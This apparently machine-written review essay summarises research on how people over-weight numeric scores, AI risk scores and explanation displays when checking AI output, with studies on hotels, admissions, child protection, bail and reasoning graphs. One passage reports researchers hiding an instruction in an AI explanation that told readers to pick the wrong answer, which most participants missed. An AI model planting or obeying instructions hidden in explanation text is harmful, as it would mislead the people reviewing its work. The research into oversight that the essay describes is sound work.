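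*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on choices like this, with more than 23,000 people. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their predictions and methods of analysis before collecting data. In nearly all of them, participants faced two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which quality to show in numerals and showed the other in words or pictures. In 20 of the experiments, people tended to favour the option that was better on the quality shown in numerals, a tendency the researchers call *quantification fixation*. The remaining experiment tested a possible explanation.

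### Hotels, employees and charities

In the first experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 a night and was rated 5.0, and Hotel Milton, which cost $100 and was rated 3.0. Half saw the ratings in numerals and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices in numerals and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out what the symbols meant. Of the people who saw numeric ratings, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numeric prices.

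The same thing happened with other choices and other ways of showing the second quality:

| Option counted | Form of the other quality | Chose it when its stronger point was in numerals | Chose it when its weaker point was in numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer, better-rated hotel | Symbols | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with better management but worse calculus grades | Letter grades | 83.8% | 68.9% |
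| Better-connected, less sustainable conference site | Words | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee likelier to advance but also to leave | Words | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Used car in better condition but less safe | Bars | 62.8% | 23.6% |
| Paid hiring: worker with the higher maths score | Bars | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Donation: charity with better finances but a weaker culture score | Bars | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Numbers might influence people more simply because they convey more information than words and pictures, so for the conference sites the researchers printed a key that matched each description to its score, such as "excellent" to 5. In another experiment they put tick marks on the bars and made people wait ten seconds before choosing, and the numerals still had an advantage of 28 percentage points. They also asked some people whether the gap between two numbers was larger than, smaller than or equal to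 the gap between two bars. Most (78%) correctly said the gaps were equal, but making the comparison didn't significantly reduce the numerals' effect.

In the promotion experiment, 27.9% of people chose the employee more likely to advance when the chances of advancing and of staying were both in numerals, and 32.7% did when both were in words, a difference that chance could explain. Putting only the chance of advancing in numerals raised the share to 44.2%, and putting only the chance of staying in numerals lowered it to 21.8%. So people's choices shifted when only one quality had a number, not just because they saw numbers.

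The effect persisted when money was at stake. In the hiring task, participants picked one of two real workers and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They knew how both workers had scored on a maths game and on a game about judging angles. The maths score was the better guide to trivia performance, so relying on it helped people who saw it in numerals. Those who saw the angles score in numerals earned about 6% less. Quantification fixation can therefore help or harm a decision, depending on whether the quality expressed as a number is the one that matters.

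In the donation tests, participants chose which of two real environmental charities would get a dollar. The last row of the table comes from 602 people chosen to represent the US population. A similar in-person test with 701 people produced a 15-point gap. The researchers then invited Facebook and Instagram users to vote on a $1,000 donation without telling them it was an experiment. The gap was 13 points, but only 236 of the planned 1,000 people took part, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

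### Why the numerals win

Chang and colleagues support an explanation based on *comparison fluency*, which is how easily people can use a piece of information to judge differences between options. Someone who reads 8/10 and 5/10 sees a difference of three at once. Someone who sees two bars has to estimate each length first, and someone who reads "likely" and "highly likely" has to decide how far apart those are. People then rely more on the difference they found easier to judge.

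If this is right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage. The researchers asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw easy scores, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With easy scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was shown in numbers, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With hard scores, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage of numbers reversed slightly.

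*Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* describes a second test, which used 90/100 and 75/100 and their awkward equivalents, 63/70 and 39/52. This time the awkward numbers only reduced the gap, from about 34 points to 25. Comparison fluency clearly contributes to the effect, but these results don't show that it is the only cause.

In the national sample, the researchers also measured how skilled people were with numbers and how comfortable they felt with them. The numerals' advantage grew by about 10 percentage points for each extra point on the six-point comfort scale, while skill made no significant difference. The researchers assigned the awkward fractions at random but couldn't do the same with comfort, so people who feel at ease with numbers may differ in other ways as well. Still, the result suggests that confident readers of dashboards aren't necessarily less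 prone to this effect.

People might also take a number as a sign that a quality is important, since somebody bothered to measure it. The researchers tested this by showing 500 people sample restaurant listings and asking whether cost or distance mattered more. Cost mattered more to 72.4% of those who saw it in numerals and 76.4% of those who saw it as symbols. The difference goes slightly against the idea that numbers signal importance, and it wasn't statistically significant. Memory also explains little. People correctly recalled 93.3% of the numeric details and 91.7% of the others, and this difference didn't predict their choices.

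Comparison fluency concerns how easy numbers are to use, not whether people defer to them. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether a number was correct or to trust its source, and Chang and colleagues leave it to future research whether numbers also seem more trustworthy. Porter's history concerns officials who want figures because they don't trust one another, whereas comparison fluency can sway a person choosing a hotel alone. Bar charts also repeatedly had less influence than plain numerals, which counts against the idea that a more technical-looking display always has more influence.

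For a reviewer, though, the result may look much like unearned authority. The manager who picks ward A because of the 3.8 might agree that the notes are just as reliable and important, and still give them less weight. A written reason for doubt could likewise get less weight than the numeric confidence score beside it, even if the designer added that score as a safeguard.

### Exact and approximate numbers

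The extra weight people give to numbers does not seem to depend on the numbers looking exact. The researchers tested this with 1,600 people who chose between a cheaper, more distant restaurant and a more expensive, nearer one. Some saw a single figure, such as $35 for a main course, and others saw a range, such as $25 to $45. The researchers had predicted that a range would weaken quantification fixation, but the numerals had an advantage of about 20 points in both cases. The experiment with interns also suggests this, because its percentages were ranges, such as 93–97%, that matched familiar letter grades.

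These results suggest that precision isn't what gives numerals their advantage over pictures, but they don't settle whether a more precise number seems more credible than a rounder one. A manager might believe "61.8% of letters concern delay" more readily than "about 60%", because the decimal suggests careful counting. The park experiment gives a small reason to doubt this, because 51/68 might look more like a real measurement than 75/100, yet it influenced people's choices less. But that experiment tested how people used awkward fractions in a trade-off, not whether they believed them. An experiment could measure the effect of precision on people who review AI output by showing them the same estimates with and without decimals, making some of the estimates wrong, and counting how often they accept each kind.

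### Scores beside real evidence

The hotel and charity experiments gave people little more than two facts about each option, whereas professionals who use algorithmic scores usually have a whole case file. Professionals also often judge one case at a time, but that alone may not stop them from giving numbers extra weight. When Chang and colleagues asked people whether they would book a single hotel, Hotel Luxe, 72.4% said yes if its rating was numeric and 40.2% said yes if its price was numeric.

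The largest recent test took place in the admissions office of a selective American university. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. Each gave a score from 1 to 10, but their scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, by about two points on average. For each applicant, the researchers decided at random which model's score the admissions officers would see beside the essays, recommendation letters and other materials. Their measure of influence, *algorithmic sensitivity*, covers only the applicants on whom the models disagreed:

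algorithmic sensitivity = share admitted when officers saw the higher score − share admitted when they saw the lower score

The shares were about 4.4% and 4.0%, a difference of 0.42 percentage points that chance could explain (p = 0.21). Larger disagreements between the models had no consistent effect. Applicants with high scores got in more often, but this doesn't show that the scores influenced anyone, because a strong application is likely to get both a high score and a place.

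Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. They seem right that there was no large effect. But with so few places, the results are also compatible with a rise of about one percentage point in an applicant's chances, which would be an improvement of roughly a quarter. Because the officers always saw some score, the experiment can't show how they would have decided with a written assessment or no assessment at all.

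*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that compared child protection decisions made with and without an algorithm's score. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and it covered 4,681 children. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They heard the full account of the caller's concerns before looking at the score. The algorithm used the family's history but not the new allegation, so the workers had important information that the score did not reflect.

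The teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but the rate of investigation barely rose with the score, whether or not they could see it. Even so, children whose teams had access to the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. That result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), while a broader index of harm combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by a small but significant amount. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to things it left out, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances.

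In the trial, the screen also showed the estimated probability of foster care in a corner, but the workers appear to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14% probability and a score of 20 meant 48%, so a score a third higher meant more than three times the risk. The workers knew that risk didn't rise evenly with the score, so discussing only the score may have done no harm, but a newcomer could easily misjudge the difference in risk.

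### When the score is wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had introduced a similar tool earlier, in 2016, but a technical fault made it miscalculate some of the scores shown to call workers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown.

The workers corrected many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating one. Workers sent 66% of all cases with this label for investigation, and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Some of the investigations of mislabelled cases may have been justified,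 since even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to what a family needs.

The workers didn't ignore the tool either. They investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory before it arrived, and 71% of the cases it gave that label afterwards. Because the label came with a rule about supervisors, we can't tell from the rise how much influence the number had.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have satisfied workers who would otherwise have checked the records. Workers trained on the scores from their first day might do worse, but the county's data can't be used to test that.

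A score can also be a poor summary when the software works correctly. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared scores from a risk assessment developed in Washington State with notes by the caseworkers who used it. The scores often did not match the risks the caseworkers described for the same families. A supervisor who compared families by score alone could therefore have ranked them differently from the caseworkers who had dealt with them.

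### Bail and hiring

Judges don't appear to defer much to scores either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They found modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, frequent overrides, and no sign so far of over-reliance. In a laboratory study they cite, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Earlier research described by Lee and colleagues found that Virginia's judges did give longer sentences to people with higher scores, but used the scores less over time.

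The strongest evidence on bail is a randomised trial with 1,891 cases. When the court had the tool's recommendation, it made the same decision 70% of the time, but it would have made many of those decisions unaided. Access to the tool made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the trial, found that when the tool's recommendation conflicted with the court's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher. Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how judges in general respond.

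Overriding a score isn't always a sign of good judgement. In the Virginia research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to be more lenient towards young defendants but harsher towards Black ones. In another study they review, of 62 bail judges, some improved on the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. The better judges gave more weight to violent charges, while the others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct.

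*Better Together* (2025) reports hiring experiments in which some recruiters saw a report on an AI-led interview while others relied on CVs. Among finalists whose CV scores were below the maximum for their role, 62% of those chosen with the report had at least mid-level ability in all three technical skills tested, compared with 32% of those chosen from CVs alone. The finalists chosen with the report had CV scores about six points lower on average. This is good evidence that recruiters can look past a weaker CV score when they have better information. But the report gave them new facts about the candidates, so the experiments can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of their format.

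### A number or a sentence?

These studies make it unlikely that experienced professionals routinely follow whatever score they see. They don't show that quantification fixation disappears at work, because none of them replaced a score with words that meant the same thing. The professionals also had richer evidence than the people choosing hotels, and several studies compared a score with no score, which changes the information as well as the format. A direct test would give all reviewers the same notes but show some of them "3.8 out of 5" and others "fairly severe", with a key showing that the two mean the same.

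*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared bare AI predictions with predictions accompanied by text from a language model. People followed the AI more often when they had the text, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy barely changed. Because the text accompanied the prediction instead of replacing it, the experiment doesn't show whether a sentence is more persuasive than a number. But it does suggest that adding prose to a prediction can make reviewers worse at spotting errors.

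## Can explanatory charts and tables make people accept a wrong or unfair model?

Many AI systems show an explanation beside each prediction, often a chart of the inputs that influenced it most. If a hospital's AI rates the severity of a complaint letter at 3.8, for example, it might add bars showing that the word "ignored" raised the score and "thanks" lowered it. Designers add these explanations to help people decide when to reject a prediction, but a reviewer may treat the mere presence of one as a reason to accept the prediction.

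### A model that failed every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani's 2026 "trust junk" experiment used a model that nobody should have accepted. It predicted who would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers usually have to pass before they can practise. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

The model was 93.7% accurate, but a rule that passed everybody would have been 94.8% accurate. Out of 1,000 candidates, the model would make 63 errors and the rule 52. They differ only on Black men, all of whom the model predicts will fail. Compared with the rule, the model gains a correct prediction for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed. Its 11 extra errors therefore mean that more of these men passed than failed, so it was wrong about most of them.

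Correll and colleagues showed each of 83 participants one of three amounts of accurate but unhelpful material about a plainly discriminatory model. Agreement with the model was 82.6% among those who saw the most and 69.5% in the other two conditions. None of the material was a reason to think the model was fair, so adding more of it should have made no difference. Correll and colleagues conclude that accurate but irrelevant data can lead people to trust such a model and form other favourable beliefs about it.

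With only about 28 people per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain. People could also agree with the model without over-relying on it, because it was right about most candidates. The experiment varied the amount of material people saw as well as its format, so several paragraphs of irrelevant prose might have worked as well as several charts. A relevant display could have had the opposite effect. For example, a table with one row for Black men and one for everyone else would show predicted pass rates of 0% and 100%, which makes the rule obvious.

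Wall, Matzen and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on how visualizations affect trust in AI in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*. They compare design choices to knobs that can produce too little trust if turned one way and too much if turned the other. They call visualizations with no meaningful connection to the model or its data "trust junk". Correll and colleagues' experiment used accurate material, which suggests that the problem extends beyond trust junk.

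### The same explanation as bars and as text

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of format. The analysis covered 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards it. This explanation appeared as colours in the data table, a bar chart or written text, all with the same information.

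When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with the text. The coloured table had no clear effect. If a third of people would switch with no explanation, the share would rise to about 71% with the bar chart and 76% with the text. But the estimates are very imprecise, with 95% intervals of 1.2 to 20.7 for the bar chart and 2.0 to 21.7 for the text. The intervals overlap so much that there is little reason to think, from this study, that one format is more persuasive than the other.

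The comparison with no explanation has another weakness, because the researchers changed the AI between the two rounds of data collection. Only the second round included the bar chart and the text. In the first round, the researchers had chosen the AI's answers in advance, while in the second they used a real statistical model, restricted so that its accuracy was the same. Some of the increase in switching may have come from this change.

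Oversight depends more on whether the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, and the d′ calculated from those rates.

| Participants and format | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all formats | 48% | 34% | 0.36 |
| No experience with AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 |
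| Experience with AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 |
| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.15 |

People without AI experience who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, as we would expect if the text gave the AI unearned authority. People with AI experience who saw the bar chart did slightly worse than chance at telling right from wrong advice (a negative d′). Spillner and colleagues report these subgroup figures descriptively and did not test the differences between them, so the negative d′ may be noise. They had planned to study something else and turned to this analysis after finding that people paid little attention to the explanations.

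The researchers discovered this by hiding an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it, partly because it appeared with the easiest student, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and people had little reason to read on. Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on their final decision in 44.8% of all cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. An explanation is therefore unlikely to expose an error that the reviewer and the AI have both made.

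### Choosing between a fair and an unfair model

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) tested whether format affects how people weigh a model's fairness against its performance. Participants repeatedly chose which of two automated investors to trust with their money. In one pair, the fair model had earned 50% for both men and women, while the biased one had earned 40% for men and 80% for women. The biased model always had the higher average return, in this case 60%. Participants saw these returns either in sentences or as bar charts.

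In the first experiment, with 1,326 people, those who read sentences chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easy to calculate the gap between men's and women's returns, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that people give more weight to differences in numerals than to differences in bars. Participants whose explanations showed they had calculated the gap in returns tended to choose the fair model.

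The advantage of text disappeared in a second experiment with 410 people, which used eight wordings and four chart designs but only two levels of bias. Participants chose the fair model 42.7% of the time with bar charts and 41.0% with text. The researchers report this small reversal as statistically significant, but they treated repeated resamplings of the same participants as new data, which makes a difference look far more certain than it is. They also argue that the two experiments shouldn't be compared, because the first covered many more levels of bias. That may be right, but then the 15-point effect holds only for some levels.

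In a third experiment, with 209 people, the researchers added a sentence to some of the charts warning that one of the models was "unfair to a specific gender". Without a warning, 38.0% of people chose the fair model, compared with 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model. When the researchers falsely put the warning on the fair model, 25.4% chose it, although the bars showed that it treated men and women identically. Here a plain sentence outweighed an accurate chart, so a format doesn't have to look technical to have unearned authority.

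Choosing the biased model wasn't necessarily a mistake in these experiments. A participant who cared only about profit had a reason to prefer it, and many participants preferred it when it favoured their own gender. No real money depended on the choices. The results show what people gave weight to, which isn't quite evidence that a chart fooled them.

### Displays meant to expose errors

Some systems add visualizations so users can catch the AI's mistakes. LinkQ, for example, answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. A language model turns the user's question into a database query, runs it and summarises the results. One diagram shows which step the system is on, and another draws the query as a network of linked items, so users can see what the system will look up.

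Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 practitioners think aloud while using LinkQ. All had worked with knowledge graphs and language models. The researchers told them that LinkQ made mistakes, demonstrated a question that produced an unexpected answer, and put warning icons on the screen. They deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

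Participants still tended to trust wrong answers. LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the 2023 Oscar for best picture. One participant remembered that the film was much older but supposed that the recent sequel might have won. Another asked about security flaws in Google Chrome and wrongly got no results. The participant found this plausible, reasoning that such a well-supported browser probably wouldn't have any. All the participants worked in AI and data science with a focus on cybersecurity, so security flaws were a familiar subject.

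Li and colleagues think the diagram of steps, which participants liked most, contributed most to the problem. It accurately showed that the system had searched the database and written a query, but it would have looked much the same if the query had been wrong. The drawing of the query was more relevant, and people who knew knowledge graphs studied it carefully. Although a query with a sensible structure can still look up the wrong film, they generally believed the answer if the structure matched what they expected, and one was certain of it before running the query.

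Some participants were less easily persuaded. Seven of the 14 followed links to check the sources and five cross-checked related facts, while four accepted answers without further checking. All 14 participants chose to read LinkQ's results in a table even though it could also draw them as a graph, so they did not simply prefer the most elaborate display. Unlike Wang and colleagues' comparison of graphs with text, the study had no group using LinkQ without the diagrams, so the case against the diagrams rests on what participants said and did. Three of the 14 had helped with LinkQ's early design.

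Kaur, Nori and colleagues found a similar problem among data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see whether two popular explanation tools helped them find common faults in models and data. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

### A few rows of a table

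Tables can have the same effect as diagrams. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking AI answers about food, chemicals and disease. Before designing it, the researchers watched five graduate students use a plain chatbot with two tables beside it. One table showed which foods, chemicals and diseases the chatbot had recognised in the question, and the other listed the facts it had retrieved. The researchers planted errors, for example by reversing the meaning of "positively correlated" and "negatively correlated" in the model's instructions. They told the students that answers might contain errors, but not where.

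Students usually read the answer first, then searched the tables for matching terms. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided the answer looked right. Another relied on the table because there was nothing else to believe. Students also wrongly assumed that items that appeared repeatedly were more important and that the top rows were more relevant. They found it hard to follow a chain from a food to a chemical to a disease when its links were in different rows.

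VArify replaces the tables with a graph that has columns for diseases, chemicals and foods. Users see a summary of the retrieved evidence and must tick a box to say they have reviewed it before they can read the answer. They can open the source of a fact, correct the system's choice of search term and ask for a new answer.

Six food scientists tried it, this time without planted errors. One noticed that the system had found very little about heart disease, discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", and corrected the search. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound in turmeric, and learned that the source described an experiment in which researchers had injected it. But two of the six sometimes overlooked the tick box, and one of them found the delayed answer confusing.

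Lee and colleagues don't claim that VArify reduces over-reliance, because they never compared it with the plain interface. In both successful checks, the user already knew enough to find the result suspicious. The researchers point out that if the system fails to retrieve a relevant fact the user has never heard of, the user has no cue to look for it. A detailed graph of what was retrieved could make such a gap even harder to suspect.

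### Feeling that one understands

Charts that explain AI models are often hard to read, so developers have started asking language models to explain the charts. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people seven such charts, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model had similar results.

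Almost all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues note that this doesn't prove feeling better informed caused the extra trust, since they measured understanding but didn't vary it separately. People who seldom used tools for explaining AI gained the most, much as people without AI experience were the most easily persuaded by text in the dropout study.

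Participants didn't have to pass a comprehension test, and the main measures don't show whether they became better at rejecting wrong predictions. Each explanation had six parts, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. So some may have taken the text as reassurance without reading all of it.

Real understanding may instead lower trust when a model is unfair. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied visual explanations of biased models and found that people who understood more tended to trust less. The two results are compatible, because a person can feel well informed without noticing the bias. If a reviewer trusted a biased model less after seeing an explanation, that would suggest the explanation had worked.

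### How extra material could persuade people

Detail may lead people to accept a wrong answer by giving them more than they can check. People who can't check everything check a sample, and adding correct but irrelevant facts makes the sample less likely to include an error. Suppose a table of 20 facts contains 3 errors and a reviewer checks 4 rows at random. The chance that all 4 are correct is 49%. If a designer adds 40 accurate but irrelevant rows, the chance rises to 81%, and the reviewer also sees more rows that seem to support the answer. The students who checked a few table rows could have been misled this way, although they mostly searched for familiar terms instead of choosing rows at random.

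People can also trust a display because it is associated with something reliable. One LinkQ user trusted an answer because it came from a database rather than the language model's training, but the model had written the query, and even a reliable database returns the wrong fact if the query is wrong. Truss and colleagues told their language model to include improvements in accuracy where available, so its explanation of the circuit board chart mentioned a study in which similar charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result is a good reason to use such charts in a factory, but it doesn't show whether this board is faulty. The bar exam model's accuracy of 93.7% could mislead people in the same way if nobody mentioned the 94.8%.

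People also invent stories that make a result seem reasonable. The LinkQ users did this with the *Gladiator* sequel and with Chrome's supposed lack of flaws. In the investment experiments, some participants made up reasons why a model might favour one gender. An explanatory display may encourage this by giving people more material for a story. The students who read meaning into the order of table rows did something similar. Once people have explained an odd result to themselves, they no longer see it as odd, so they don't check it.

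The trust junk experiment can't separate these mechanisms, because adding panels gives people more to check, more signs of expertise and more material for stories all at once. A follow-up could keep the number of panels fixed and change what they contain. One group might see irrelevant facts about the exam, another the credentials of the model's developers, and a third the pass rates the model predicts for each race and gender. If the third group still accepted the model as often as the others, the amount of material would be the most likely reason people accepted it.

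## When does a structured format help people find an AI's errors?

A diagram of an AI's reasoning, unlike LinkQ's diagram of steps, can show which claims support which conclusion, so a bad step might stand out. The diagram could also make weak reasoning look thorough. Experiments have found that some structured formats help and others do harm, and one study found both.

### Argument graphs on two kinds of puzzle

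Wang and colleagues presented the same reasoning as a graph and as text, and tested the two formats on 204 people. Each person saw one format and one kind of puzzle, verbal or visual. The task in an easy verbal puzzle was to work out when somebody could have gone to the park, given where they had been hour by hour. A hard one might involve working out the order of seven objects. The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and the task was to choose the option that completed the pattern.

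In the graph, each box held one claim, and coloured lines showed which other claims it supported or counted against. The text version had headings and bullet points, so the experiment didn't compare either format with ordinary paragraphs.

For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning and then made a final choice. The AI argued for a wrong answer in five of the puzzles. Besides over-reliance and appropriate reliance, Wang and colleagues measured *error correction*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

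| Change with the graph, in percentage points | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | −14.4 | about +11 (not significant) |
| Right answers rejected | about +3 (not significant) | +18.6 |
| Appropriate reliance | about +3 (not significant) | −16.5 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression coefficients.

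On verbal puzzles, the graph helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where over-reliance fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. Wang and colleagues found no benefit on easy puzzles, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning, so the study could easily have missed a benefit there.

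On visual puzzles, the graph made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that it made flawed reasoning seem more credible than it was. They point out that people spent less time on each puzzle with the graph (28.2 seconds, against 36.7 with the text), as if they felt they understood the reasoning and so didn't check it. But most of the fall in appropriate reliance came from people rejecting right answers. Added credibility alone wouldn't explain that, and confusion caused by the graph seems to have mattered at least as much.

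### Why people disliked the format that helped them

People's ratings went the opposite way from their performance. On verbal puzzles, graph users rated their satisfaction 0.76 points lower than text readers did on a seven-point scale. They also found the format less usable, felt they had learned less and reported more mental effort. On visual puzzles, graph users rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher and their engagement 0.99 points higher, but again reported more mental effort. Each person used only one format, so these ratings compare separate groups and don't record anyone's choice between the two.

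The graph may have received low ratings partly because it helped people notice the AI's mistakes. About 23% of those who used it on verbal puzzles said their confidence in the design depended on whether the AI reasoned correctly, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. One participant stopped trusting the AI to give a correct answer after finding a mistake. A company that chose its review software by user satisfaction could therefore reject a display because it made the AI's mistakes obvious.

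Many tools of this kind have little evidence behind them except users' opinions. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, which draws a model's reasoning as a graph so that people can diagnose errors. Its user evaluation consisted of two case studies and 16 interviews. Interviews can show whether people like such a tool, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that liking a tool is a poor guide to whether people find more errors with it.

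### Matching the diagram to the problem

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with Larkin and Simon's idea that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. To put seven objects in order, a solver makes a chain of deductions, such as "the mango is fifth, so the kiwi must be sixth". The graph has a box for each deduction and a line to whatever depends on it, so a reader can check the deductions one at a time.

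A visual puzzle depends on how shapes change across a grid. The graph turns those changes into phrases such as "left size: medium, small, large", and the reader has to check each phrase against the picture. Participants in the graph group asked for colours and marks on the shapes themselves, as did 12 of the 44 people in the text group, which suggests that neither format suited the puzzle. Wang and colleagues add that a diagram drawn on top of the picture might work well.

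Research on business software had reached a similar view decades earlier. In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) found that people perform better when the form of the information matches the task. Vessey explains, in a passage quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*, that people with a matching format don't have to convert what they see before they can use it. Vessey and Galletta also warned that giving managers the displays they want would do little to improve their performance, and advised designers to study the task instead.

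The theory is less good at predicting results. In Vessey and Galletta's own experiment, a matching format made people faster, but the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Tables produced more accurate answers than graphs even on spatial questions, where the theory favoured graphs. After a format has failed, it is also easy to say that it must not have matched the task.

The type of error may matter as well as the type of puzzle. Before the main experiment, two coders examined the AI's arguments for wrong answers. On verbal puzzles, the AI typically drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence. On visual puzzles, it was more likely to get the evidence wrong, for example by misdescribing a shape. A line between two boxes can draw attention to a bad inference, but it can't show that the text in a box misstates a shape's size. This would explain why the graph failed to help on visual puzzles, though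 not why it did harm. Researchers could test the idea with verbal puzzles in which the AI reasons correctly from a misquoted clue.

The graph's benefit also seems to depend on effort. Wang and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait called *need for cognition*. On verbal puzzles, the graph reduced over-reliance by 19.5 points among people who scored high on this trait, with no reliable change among the rest. The researchers conclude that a graph helps only those who are willing to work through it. But across both kinds of puzzle, the more people enjoyed thinking hard, the more the graph also led them to reject right answers, so it may have made them more suspicious of answers in general as well as better at spotting wrong ones.

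### Six ways to lay out a model's reasoning

A study of written reasoning by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, seems at first to support less structure. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, using six layouts. They kept 27 problems that the model solved correctly in every layout, then inserted one error at a known place in some of the solutions.

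Fifty students took part. For the error-finding task, each looked at solutions, some correct and some flawed, to one problem in all six layouts and said which step was wrong, if any. The table shows how many flawed solutions they noticed, how often they then located the error, and how often they reported an error in a correct solution.

| Layout | Noticed an error | Found the faulty step | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
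|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| A plan, then the working | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
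| A general template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

People noticed that something was wrong about equally often across the layouts, but they were better at finding the error with plain steps than with a plan first. With plain steps, all but one of those who pointed to a step chose the right one, while with a plan first, nine of 21 chose the wrong one. That difference is hard to dismiss as chance.

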